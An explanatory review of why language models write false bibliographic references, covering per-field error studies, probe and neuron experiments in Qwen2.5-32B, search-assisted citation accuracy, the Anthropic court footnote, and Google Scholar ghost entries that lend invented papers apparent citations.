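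## Neurons linked to errors in single fields

If a model can calculate the year of a reference, as Haiku did for *Polymer*, errors in different fields may have different causes inside the model. To test this, Chen and colleagues had nine open models write 108,000 references from memory and marked every field right or wrong. They then searched one of the models for neurons that are more active when a particular field is wrong.

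### Accuracy by field

The nine models have 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each wrote lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics in each of eight citation styles, for a total of 12,000 references per model. A program looked up each reference's DOI in OpenAlex, or searched for the title if there was no DOI, and compared the fields with the record. If the match was incomplete, GPT-5.4-mini searched the web and could overrule the first verdict. Two human experts reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them.

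| Field | Nine models, 15 references requested | Qwen2.5-32B, 15 requested | Qwen2.5-32B, 5 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3.4–13.3% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| Venue | 12.5–38.6% | 38.6% | 39.8% |
| Title | 10.9–40.2% | 40.2% | 45.8% |
| Year | 21.5–40.6% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| DOI | 6.4–53.5% | 53.5% | 54.9% |
| All five | 0.4–8.0% | 8.0% | 10.5% |

Author lists were the least accurate field for every model, regardless of how many references were requested. When asked for 15 references, no model got more than 13.3% of author lists right, while seven of the nine got between 29% and 40% of titles right. Chen and colleagues also say that venues are always less accurate than titles, but their figures include an exception, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model retrained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

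Corrupted references, which have a real title and at least one false field, were again more common than correct ones. They made up about 32% of the references when Qwen2.5-32B wrote lists of 15, four times the share that were correct. The ratio was similar in Niimi's test of GPT-4.1, but only 17% of GPT-4.1's references were to papers that don't exist, whereas about 60% of Qwen's titles were wrong.

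Oddly, more of Qwen2.5-32B's DOIs than its titles were correct, so at least 13% of its references must have combined a correct DOI with a wrong title. Rao and Callison-Burch report that earlier studies of references to real works found the opposite order, with titles the most accurate field and DOIs the least. The description of the checking program doesn't define a correct DOI. If the program counted any DOI that led to a real record, it would have accepted DOIs belonging to other papers, like those GPT-4o attached to invented references in the psychiatric test.

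Accuracy was also highest for the first two references in a list and stayed at a lower level from the third onwards. The models seem to have started with the works they had learned best, which would help explain why longer lists were less accurate.

Citation style made no measurable difference. Author lists were wrong in 86% to 89% of references across styles, and no field's error rate varied by as much as four percentage points. But the test was weak, because the model had to fill the same five slots, apparently with the title first, whichever style the request named. A normal APA reference puts the authors first, which may make the title harder to recall, and the experiment couldn't detect such an effect.

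### One wrong name fails the whole list

The 13% accuracy for authors seems to contradict Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 learns first authors early, in large part because the two studies scored authors differently. Niimi marked the first author and the co-authors separately, while Chen and colleagues gave the whole list one label. GPT-4.1's "Mega" reference has a correct first author and false co-authors, so it gets some credit under Niimi's scoring but none under a single label.

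Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, scored the names individually. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight disciplines and asked who wrote them. Their main error rate for a paper is

error = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

where M is the number of correct names, H the number of false names and U the number of real authors left out. The "Mega" reference has one correct name, four false ones and seven omissions, so its error would be 11/12, or about 0.92.

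Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth author 70.5% of the time. It was no more accurate on last authors, who are often the senior researchers. These figures understate its errors because they exclude answers in which every name was wrong. Across the whole sample, which included many obscure papers, GPT-4o's average error was 0.91, compared with 0.36 for papers with more than 4,096 citations.

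The models also tended to add authors, listing an average of 2.5 names for single-author papers, of which 2.3 were false. A model that recalls the first author and then adds plausible coauthors will nearly always fail a test that scores the list as a whole. Author lists are still not easy to recall, but the gap between 13% for authors and 40% for titles is a poor measure of how well a model recalls individual names.

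### What the probes could read

For the rest of the study Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the nine. They fed its finished references back into it, with tags marking where each field began and ended, and recorded its internal state at every token. For each field and layer they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that calculates

P(field is false) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the state, a list of numbers, w assigns a weight to each number, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. Training finds the weights that best separate false fields from correct ones.

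They report the results as AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two false examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The false example has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

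When they trained and tested a probe on the same field, its AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92. When they tested it on a different field, the AUC was between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing. They conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. Mistral Small, the only other model they tested this way, showed more overlap between fields.

The result is surprising, because the fields of a reference tend to be right or wrong together. If they succeeded independently, Qwen2.5-32B would have got all five right in

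0.131 × 0.402 × 0.406 × 0.386 × 0.535 ≈ 0.4%

of its references in lists of 15. It actually managed 8.0%. The likely reason is that the model knows some papers well and others hardly at all, and a probe that picked up this difference would work on every field.

Zhong and colleagues found a signal of that kind in a newer model of the same family, Qwen3-32B. They used the model's state at the last token of the question, before it had written any names, to predict the logarithm of the paper's citation count. The prediction accounted for about 62% of the variation, compared with 13% for one based only on the words of the title. When they suppressed the signal, the model made more errors on papers whose authors it otherwise named correctly.

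Qwen2.5-32B may well contain a similar signal that Chen's probes didn't use. A probe relies on whatever best separates its training examples, which for authors could be something found only in names. The near-chance results show that the five probes depend on different information, but they don't rule out a weaker common signal.

Some of that local information may be superficial. The probes already did well in the early layers, where a model's state still mostly reflects the token itself and its neighbours. The author probe had an AUC of 0.892 at its worst layer, the 8th of 64, and 0.935 at its best, the 46th. The year probe peaked in layer 2 and declined afterwards. A probe could score well on years just by learning that some years are right more often than others.

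Author names offer similar clues. Correct author lists often belong to famous papers, while small models fill invented lists with common surnames, as Smith and colleagues found with Qwen3 8B. Chen and colleagues used different topics for training and testing, but a famous paper on attention, for instance, could appear under several topics. A classifier given only the text of each field would show how much of the AUC comes from such clues. Zhong and colleagues included such a comparison, but Chen and colleagues did not.

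The probes also can't show when the error arose. Chen and colleagues introduce them as a way to find out whether the model has gone wrong internally before it writes anything, but they measured the model's states over the finished text, which already contained the false name or year.

### From 1.77 million neurons to a few dozen

A probe uses the model's whole internal state. To find individual neurons, Chen and colleagues used a measure called CETT. It comes from *ReLU² Wins* (2024), a study of how many neurons a model can skip without much effect, where the letters stand for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, adapted it to measure how much a single neuron contributes to its layer's output:

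CETT = |a| × ‖u‖ / ‖y‖

Here, a is the neuron's activation, u is its output weights, y is the layer's total output, and double bars mean a vector's length. A neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of length 0.5, in a layer whose output has length 50, scores 2 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.02. The score includes the weights because a very active neuron has little influence if its output weights are close to zero.

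Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 27,648 such neurons each, or 1,769,472 in total. Chen and colleagues averaged each neuron's CETT over the tokens of a field and used the averages to predict whether the field was false. With so many neurons and far fewer references, an ordinary regression could find a perfect but meaningless fit. They therefore used an elastic net, which minimises

prediction error + α × (0.8 Σ|v| + 0.1 Σv²)

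where v stands for the weights given to the neurons and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum pushes most weights to exactly zero. The second makes it easier for neurons with similar activity to share the weight, so that the regression doesn't pick one of them arbitrarily.

They repeated the regression 20 times on random halves of the data and kept the neurons that it selected in more than 60% of runs. Of these, they kept only those with positive weights, which contribute more when the field is false. As a check, they shuffled the labels and ran the procedure again, and no neuron passed.

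| Field | Neurons kept | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | Late layers (41.5%) |
| Year | 129 | Late layers (46.5%) |
| Authors | 78 | Middle layers (60.3%) |
| Venue | 51 | Early layers (49.0%) |
| DOI | 30 | Early layers (66.7%) |

Even the largest group is only 0.013% of the total. But the counts don't measure how much of the model is involved in each field, because they depend on the penalty, which Chen and colleagues tuned separately for each field, and on the 60% cut-off.

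### Switching the neurons off and turning them up

A neuron's activity can predict an error without helping to cause it. To test whether one group of neurons helps cause errors, Chen and colleagues multiplied the group's activations by a fixed number while Qwen2.5-32B wrote new references. Multiplying by 0 switches the neurons off, and multiplying by 4 makes them four times as active. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, in five trials.

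Each row below gives the accuracy of one field when they changed that field's own neurons.

| Field | No change | Off (×0) | Half (×0.5) | Double (×2) | Fourfold (×4) | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 76.5% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 24.2% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 44.3% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 41.1% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
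| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 57.3% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Switching off the title neurons raised title accuracy by 6.5 points, and switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy by 6.2 points. These are the main evidence that the method could reduce errors. But each condition covered only ten topics, two styles and five references per request, or about 100 references, so a gain of 6.5 points is six or seven of them. The printed percentages fit 74 correct titles out of 97 before the change and 82 out of 99 after it. If we treat the references as independent, the standard error of the difference is

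√(0.763 × 0.237 / 97 + 0.828 × 0.172 / 99) ≈ 0.057

The true effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 18. The range for authors is almost the same. This calculation is rough because both runs used the same requests, but the gains could easily be due to chance.

The other fields don't add much support. Switching off the neurons linked to each field lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for years and 6.1 points for venues, and raised it by 0.6 points for DOIs. Across all five fields, accuracy rose by an average of 1.0 point. Chen and colleagues suggest that switching off the venue neurons completely was too disruptive, because halving them left venue accuracy unchanged. But halving the year neurons lowered year accuracy slightly more than switching them off did.

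It is also doubtful that each group of neurons affects its own field in particular. Switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy to 23.7%, but making the DOI neurons four times as active raised it by the same amount, and switching off the year neurons raised it to 23.2%. Chen and colleagues take some of these side effects as a sign that fields share some mechanisms, but with about 100 references per condition, random variation is a simpler explanation.

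### The evidence from amplification

Turning the neurons up had a more consistent effect. All five fields became less accurate when their own neurons were twice as active, and less accurate still at four times. The most dramatic result is the least informative, because quadrupling the activity of the title neurons damaged every field. Title accuracy fell to 4.7%, author accuracy to zero, years to 10.6%, venues to 8.2% and DOIs to 2.4%. The model still produced references in the right format, so the output hadn't collapsed altogether.

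The strongest evidence that these neurons affect a single field comes from doubling the activity of the author neurons. Author accuracy dropped from 17.5% to 13.3%, while accuracy on the other four fields rose slightly. Quadrupling the activity of the DOI neurons similarly made DOIs less accurate and every other field more accurate. However, Chen and colleagues switched random neurons off but did not turn any up, so we don't know how much harm comes from making any few dozen neurons more active.

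### The comparison with random neurons

Chen and colleagues also compared switching off the selected neurons with switching off random ones. Switching off the selected neurons gave higher accuracy in four fields and practically the same accuracy in venues. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which considers the direction and relative size of the differences, gave p = 0.062, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

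After they left out the tie, the test had only four differences to work with. If the choice of neurons didn't matter, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all four would be positive with probability (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625. That is the lowest p-value the test can give with four fields, however large the differences are, just as the 0.031 for amplification is the lowest it can give with five. Comparing the selected neurons with no change at all, which is the comparison that matters for reducing errors, gives a p-value of about 0.31.

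Switching off random neurons, at most a few hundred out of 1.77 million, lowered title accuracy from 76.3% to 59.9%. This fall accounts for most of the selected title neurons' 22.9-point advantage over random ones, and only 6.5 points come from an improvement. One would expect so few random neurons to make almost no difference in a model this large. The fall suggests either that results vary a lot from run to run or that something else changed between the conditions.

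The starting figure for titles is also strange. In the main benchmark, Qwen2.5-32B got 45.8% of titles right when asked for five references, against 76.3% here. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of topics, since title accuracy ranged from almost zero on some topics to over 90% on others. But easier topics should have raised accuracy in the other fields too, and those hardly differ between the two samples. Accuracy went from 16.0% to 17.5% for authors, for example, and from 54.9% to 54.6% for DOIs.

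### Hallucination neurons in other models

Chen and colleagues took their general approach from Gao and colleagues, who looked for neurons linked to false answers of any kind. Gao and colleagues asked six open models each trivia question ten times, and kept the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. They then used sparse regression on the neurons' CETT values to select less than 0.1% of each model's neurons, and called these H-Neurons. A classifier based on H-Neurons correctly classified 70% to 84% of trivia answers as true or false, compared with 56% to 68% for one based on the same number of random neurons.

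Chen and colleagues describe Gao and colleagues' work as showing that suppressing H-Neurons reduces factual errors. But its main experiments measured what Gao and colleagues call over-compliance, which includes accepting false premises, following misleading passages, giving up correct answers when challenged and obeying harmful instructions. These behaviours generally became more common as the neurons became more active. The neurons may encourage a model to give an answer whether or not it has one, somewhat like the features that switched off Haiku's refusal. Gao and colleagues write that simply turning neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination.

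Later studies confirmed that neuron activity contains signs of false answers, but had much less success in preventing those answers. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors on six kinds of task in five models. The average AUC was 0.783 on the kind of task a detector was trained on and 0.563 on a different kind, a drop similar to the one between fields of a reference. Some of the tasks, such as finding security flaws in code, have little in common with recalling facts, so poor transfer is less surprising there. Switching off the selected neurons in three of the models changed the rate of false answers by only 0.2 percentage points.

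In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for medical questions. Their probes reached AUCs between 0.77 and 0.86 in four models, but 500 neurons chosen at random from the same layer came within 0.007 of the probes' AUC in every model, so the information was spread widely. Changing the selected neurons had no significant advantage over the controls in any of 16 comparisons, though several comparisons included too few false answers to detect a modest effect.

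*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which switching off H-Neurons made a model less accurate. Gemma 3 4B answered 49.6% of trivia questions correctly before the change, 47.2% after it, and 48.2% when random neurons from the same layers were switched off instead. Cavus and colleagues count the drop as evidence that the neurons have a causal role, which is fair, but if the neurons produced false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy.

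They also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the regression had left out. This probably explains why neurons that predict errors so well are poor targets. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a sparse regression needs only one of them, and small changes in the data can change which one is selected. Switching off the selected neuron leaves the others working.

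Chen and colleagues guard against part of this problem by resampling repeatedly and discarding neurons that the regression selects only occasionally, but this doesn't show that the remaining neurons are the only ones that carry the signal. If two neurons are nearly identical, the regression may select one in some runs and the other in the rest, so that neither is selected in 60% of runs and both stay active during the experiment. That could explain why switching off the selected neurons had so little effect on most fields, even if the model does handle errors in each field separately.

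## When the model can search: wrong details and works that exist only as citations

Most of the tests described so far had models write references from memory. Many chatbots can now search the web first, which helps because a publisher's page usually lists every field of a reference. But models still get details wrong when the right page is available, and the web also contains references to papers that don't exist.

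### Known papers, with search switched on

Rao and Callison-Burch tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each with its maker's own search tool. They asked each model for the BibTeX entries of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each request gave the paper's title and first author, as a researcher might in conversation, but no year, venue or identifier.

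They compared nine fields with publishers' and databases' records, accepting the details of either a preprint or its published version. They sorted the papers into three groups by citation count and date, to separate what the models had memorized from what they had to look up. The popular papers were the most cited in their venues from 2010 to 2022, the little-cited ones ranked in the bottom quarter of their venues, and the recent ones dated from 2025 or 2026.

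| Field | All papers | Popular | Little cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 91.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Entry type (article, conference paper and so on) | 91.1% | 99.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 87.6% | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
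| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| All fields together | 83.6% | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

Only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field, but most of the faults were omissions. Models left out 10.1% of the fields, got 3.5% partly right, made up 1.8%, and took 1.0% from another paper or the wrong version. The scores for titles and first authors are weak evidence of how well the models search, because the request supplied both. Titles lost marks mainly for small differences in formatting.

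Rao and Callison-Burch think models rely on memory even when they search, because accuracy drops from popular to recent papers even though the models searched for more than 97% of the recent ones. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 entries, 48 of them for popular papers, and still got 85.1% of the fields in those entries right. They think a model often finds the right paper and then writes the entry from memory instead of copying it. They could not check this directly because the search tools do not show where each field came from.

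One of their own results suggests another cause. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for the AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Memory can't easily explain this gap, because OpenAI gives October 2024 as GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, before any of these papers came out. But search engines had had less time to index the 2026 papers. The quality of the search tool seems to matter too, since Gemini got 83.4% of fields right on recent papers, while GPT-5 and Claude got 56.9% and 54.7%.

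### Which fields fail together

When the first author was wrong or missing, the title was too in 71% of cases. When the title was wrong, the author was wrong in only 33%. Rao and Callison-Burch see two kinds of failure in this asymmetry, but it mostly reflects how common each error was, because titles failed more than twice as often as authors. The size of the overlap is more informative. If the two fields failed independently, both would be wrong in

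0.089 × 0.194 ≈ 1.7%

of entries. The actual share was 0.71 × 0.089 ≈ 6.3%, nearly four times as high. Venues and DOIs were even more closely linked, with the DOI wrong in 98% of the entries that had a wrong venue.

The researchers' explanation is "wholesale substitution", in which a model returns an entry for a different paper. They asked GPT-5 for a 2016 paper by Yamashita and others, "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy" (an operation for cancer of the upper urinary tract). It returned "Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy", a real paper with the same first author and year but from a different journal.

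However, they found only 14 such substitutions among 1,372 faulty entries, too few to explain the overlap. Blank replies probably explain more of it. Every BibTeX entry begins with a type, and the type was wrong or missing in 8.9% of cases but made up in only 3.7%. That leaves roughly 145 replies with no type, which suggests they contained no usable entry. Each of those replies would count as wrong in every field. The first author was wrong or missing in only about 250 entries, so blank replies may account for more than half of them.

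About two thirds of the faulty entries had just one or two errors. Gemini, for example, gave the right title, authors, year and venue for "Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks" but listed the pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. Both ranges cover nine pages, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the model retained the paper's length but not its position in the volume. It could equally have repeated a mistake from another reference list.

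With search, the typical false reference in this test was a real paper with one or two wrong details. The test could not measure how often a model with search invents papers, because every request named a real paper.

### Fetching the record instead of writing it

Rao and Callison-Burch also tried to repair the entries with a program called clibib. It takes an identifier, link or title and fetches the matching entry from a server run by the reference manager Zotero. The server draws on Crossref, PubMed and other databases, and no language model writes any part of the entry.

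They used clibib in two ways. GPT-5 and Claude could call it themselves while searching. Alternatively, a separate program fetched the record after a model had finished, and the model then revised its entry to match. To avoid revising with the wrong paper's details, this program compared the words in the requested and fetched titles:

overlap = words in both titles / words in either title

The program discarded any record with an overlap below 0.3. Without words such as "of" and "after", the two nephroureterectomy titles contain 11 different words between them and share two. Their overlap is 2/11, or 0.18, so the program would reject the match.

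| Model | Search only | Model calls clibib | Revision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | Not possible | 94.9% |

Revision raised the share of completely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. When the models called clibib themselves, they introduced errors into 4.8% of those fields. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that searching and revising should be separate steps.

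The comparison was uneven, though. The revision program seems to have looked up each paper by the link or DOI in the researchers' test set, while a model calling clibib had to find the identifier first. Someone who knows only a title and an author would also have to find it, so the 78.3% is probably optimistic for ordinary use.

An experiment by Stefan Szeider, which Rao and Callison-Burch summarise, isolates the copying step better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 computer science papers from deliberately vague descriptions. With web search, 28.2% of its bibliography entries were perfect, compared with 82.7% when software exported the entries directly from DBLP, a computer science database. When Claude used the same database but wrote the entries itself, it left out the DOI, volume and pages 36.5% of the time.

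### A link to the right article

In 2025, Claude got the title and authors wrong when lawyers defending Anthropic asked it to cite a real article. Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO had sued the company over its use of song lyrics to train Claude (Fortune, 2025). Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, supported a particular margin of error for sampling in a sworn statement. An associate at the law firm Latham & Watkins found an article through Google that backed Chen's figure. Ivana Dukanovic, another associate, gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation.

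Dukanovic (2025) explained the error to the court in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reprints the footnote the firm had filed.

| Field | The footnote | The article |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke |
| Title | "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" | "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", with a subtitle about how to define the margin of error |
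| Journal and year | American Statistician, 2024 | The same |
| Volume and pages | 78, 437–449 | The same, but only after the firm's staff had corrected them |
| Link | Leads to the article | |

Dutant and Staffel are real philosophers. Their names, the journal and the invented title fit together about as well as those in the hybrid references that models write from memory.

Claude may have produced these details from memory. Dukanovic does not say whether Claude opened the link. The link contains the journal's ISSN, an eight-digit number that identifies a periodical, followed by the year 2024. A model could work out the journal and the year from those digits alone, which Claude got right, but not the title or authors, which it got wrong. If so, Claude never used the article, and pasting a link into a chatbot does not guarantee that the model will read the page.

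Claude changed two other references while formatting them. "Computing Necessary Sample Size" became "Sample Size Estimation", and Windward Environmental LLC became "Lower Windward Environmental LLC". The firm's staff missed all these errors, although they had opened the link and read the article to check that it supported Chen.

The two sides described the footnote differently. Dukanovic called it "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority", since the article exists and supports the testimony. Concord Music's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) accuses Anthropic of playing down a hallucination and points out that Claude fabricated the title and authors. Both descriptions are accurate. The footnote is a corrupted reference, but we know that only because Dukanovic could say which article Claude had been asked to cite. Anyone who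 searched for the title would have taken it for a hybrid. The magistrate judge struck part of Chen's statement, according to Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert's Declaration*.

### How a missing paper gets a record

A model that does read what it finds can still go wrong if other people have already cited a paper that does not exist. The way Google Scholar counts citations makes this more likely. Its software extracts the references from each paper it covers and tries to match them to documents in its index. When there is no match, Google Scholar can create an entry from the reference alone and label it "[CITATION]", as Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025).

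Such an entry has a title, authors and a citation count, but no abstract and usually no link to a text. Many are for real works, such as books that exist only in print, and some are for Tay's own blog posts. A nonexistent paper can get an entry in the same way, and each further paper that cites it raises the count. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao et al., 2026) reports a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent publications that other papers already cite. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar apparently do not create entries for references they can't match.

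The matching can also fail in the opposite direction. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report that Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that a dental journal had cited one of Cabanac's works. Cabanac did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a 2021 preprint, and Google Scholar had evidently treated the two as the same work. A loose match like this adds a false citation to a real paper's count and makes the false reference look genuine.

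### The art of writing a scientific article

Papers that exist only as citations are older than language models. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor in Leiden, noticed a curious reference in an Elsevier journal's author guidelines: "The art of writing a scientific article", by J. Van der Geer, J.A.J. Hanraads and R.A. Lupton, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications* (2000). In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) established that neither the article nor the journal existed. Somebody had made up the reference to show authors Elsevier's format.

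By then it had almost 400 citations. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reports that nearly 90% came from conference papers, and nearly two thirds of those were in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference volumes. Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies citations at Middlesex University, suspected that some authors had typed their papers into the template and forgotten to delete the example, while others had not realized they should replace it. Futility Closet's *Nonentity* (2021) reports that the count had passed a thousand by February 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT.

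The phantom reference looks much like a hybrid produced by a language model. Kroonenberg had a former colleague called John van de Geer. There is also a real *Journal of Science Communication*, but according to ScienceAlert it began in 2002, two years after the supposed article. Someone who found these near matches while checking a reference list today would probably suspect a chatbot.

It spread differently, however. Authors inherited the phantom reference from a template, so its details stayed almost the same from paper to paper. The year was sometimes 2010 instead of 2000, but the volume was still 163 and the pages 51–59. We would expect this consistency if people are copying a reference rather than generating it afresh.

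### A ghost with 43 citations

Tay's main example is "Education Governance and Datafication", supposedly by Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Both are real education researchers who have written together on similar subjects, including a 2019 article and a 2020 book chapter, but they did not write this. When Tay looked, the title had a "[CITATION]" entry in Google Scholar and 43 citations.

Google Scholar dated two of the citing papers to 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Tay took this as a sign that people might have started the error by mistyping or merging real references, though the citing papers were so poor that Tay wasn't sure of their dates. Others could then have found the entry, assumed the work was real and cited it.

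A reader who replied to the article checked the citing papers and came to a different conclusion. Of the 41 the reader could follow up, one was dated 31 December 2023 and the rest were from 2024 or later, mostly 2025. The paper that Google Scholar dated to 2021 was submitted to its journal in 2025. The 2019 paper cited a different work by one of the two authors.

The references also varied, and the reader counted at least 30 versions. Nine references were to books from the publisher Routledge, with different subtitles and years, and four were to entries in an Oxford encyclopedia, each with its own made-up DOI. Only three were identical, all to the same nonexistent article in *Education and Information Technologies*, a real journal.

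It looks as though chatbots wrote many similar references separately and Google Scholar grouped them under one title, which is not how the Elsevier phantom spread. If so, the 43 citations reflect how often models link Williamson and Piattoeva with the subject, rather than how often people copied a reference. Models may link Luxton-Reilly with novice programmers in the same way. A later study of the same invented reference, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, also describes its versions as predictable recombinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. In a later article, Tay attributes almost all of the fabricated references in recent studies to chatbots that write references without looking them up.

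Whatever its origin, the entry can mislead anyone who checks it. A researcher who searches for the title sees a work by two suitable authors with dozens of citations, just as they would for a genuine but obscure book.

### When a search finds the copies

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which could search the web, to find the Williamson and Piattoeva paper. It replied confidently that the paper existed, but the source it gave was another journal's web page that cited the nonexistent paper. A paid version that reasons for longer found a social media post in which the supposed authors had disowned the paper, but only for some wordings of Tay's question.

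Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so a chatbot is unlikely to see the "[CITATION]" entry. Instead, it finds papers that cite the nonexistent work, or library catalogues and other sites that have imported the same data. A person can also mistake these for proof that the work exists, but would usually look for the article on the journal's own site too. If the article is missing from the volume where it should be, that is much stronger evidence than a citation in someone's reference list.

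Tools such as Elicit and Consensus avoid much of this risk by searching scholarly indexes instead of the open web. Tay also describes a design in which the model writes no bibliographic details. The search returns passages, each with a code, and the model cites a passage by its code alone. Ordinary software then checks that the code belongs to a retrieved document and replaces it with the stored reference. The model can still misrepresent what the document says, but it cannot invent an author or a page number.

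### An inherited reference at NeurIPS

One of the 100 false references from NeurIPS 2025 is "Neuralrgb-d: Neural representations for depth estimation and scene mapping", attributed to Z. Zhu and five others. The reference cites the 2022 proceedings of CVPR, a computer vision conference, which contain no such paper. Ansari found an identical reference in the first version of a preprint by Beltran and colleagues about endoscopic imaging. Later versions correct it.

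Ansari suggests that a language model learned the reference from the preprint during training and reproduced it for the NeurIPS authors, and calls this "contamination inheritance". The match is good evidence that the reference was not invented afresh, since two models, or one model on two occasions, would be unlikely to produce the same title and the same six names. But it doesn't show that a model learned the reference in training. The preprint is apparently an early draft of the NeurIPS paper, so the authors could have kept the entry in their own files.

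The dates also count against Ansari's explanation. Ansari calls the preprint "a 2022 version", but its arXiv number is from December 2024. A model would have had to learn the reference within months, from what may have been a single appearance. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 reached the halfway point between guessing and recall only at about 90 citations. Tay likewise objects to the general idea that models learn ghost references in training, arguing that such errors are too rare in the training text to have much influence. Neither Tay nor Ansari tested the idea.

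The preprint therefore dates the reference to 2024 or earlier, but doesn't show who or what wrote it. The reference may draw on two real papers from CVPR 2022, "Neural RGB-D Surface Reconstruction" by Dejan Azinović and colleagues and "NICE-SLAM" by Zihan Zhu and colleagues. "NICE-SLAM" is about mapping indoor scenes with a depth camera. A language model or a tired author could have blended the two.

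## Why authors, reviewers and editors miss them

Even people with good reason to be careful overlook false references that a search for the title would expose. In May 2025 the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission published a report on chronic disease in children. One of the report's more than 500 references credits the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a paper in the journal *JAMA Pediatrics* on changes in American teenagers' mental health and substance use during the COVID-19 pandemic. Keyes studies that subject but did not write the paper, as NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* first reported.

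McDuffie and Benadjaoud (2025) report in *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies* that the listed co-authors did not write the paper either, and that the journal confirmed it had not published it. In *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, Tuquero (2025) found that the DOI did not work and that the volume and issue led to an article with a different title and different authors.

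The report cited the paper for the reasonable-looking claim that about 20–25% of adolescents reported symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% reported symptoms of depression. When the government corrected the report, it cited a real survey summary with figures of 21% and 17%. Someone who knew the field could have read both the claim and the reference without noticing anything odd.

The White House blamed "formatting issues". Some links in the report contained a marker that ChatGPT leaves in its output, but the press secretary would not say whether anyone had used AI. It is also unclear whether anybody checked the references before publication.

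Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University's School of Nursing, used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. In the interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 林 (2026) reports that Topaz, knowing that chatbots invent references, verified the whole list and revised the text several times. Topaz still missed a false reference that the chatbot had added. An editor questioned it a few weeks after submission, according to Bove (2026) in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* adds that the reference had already passed several layers of peer review, though it describes the text as a scientific paper rather than a commentary.

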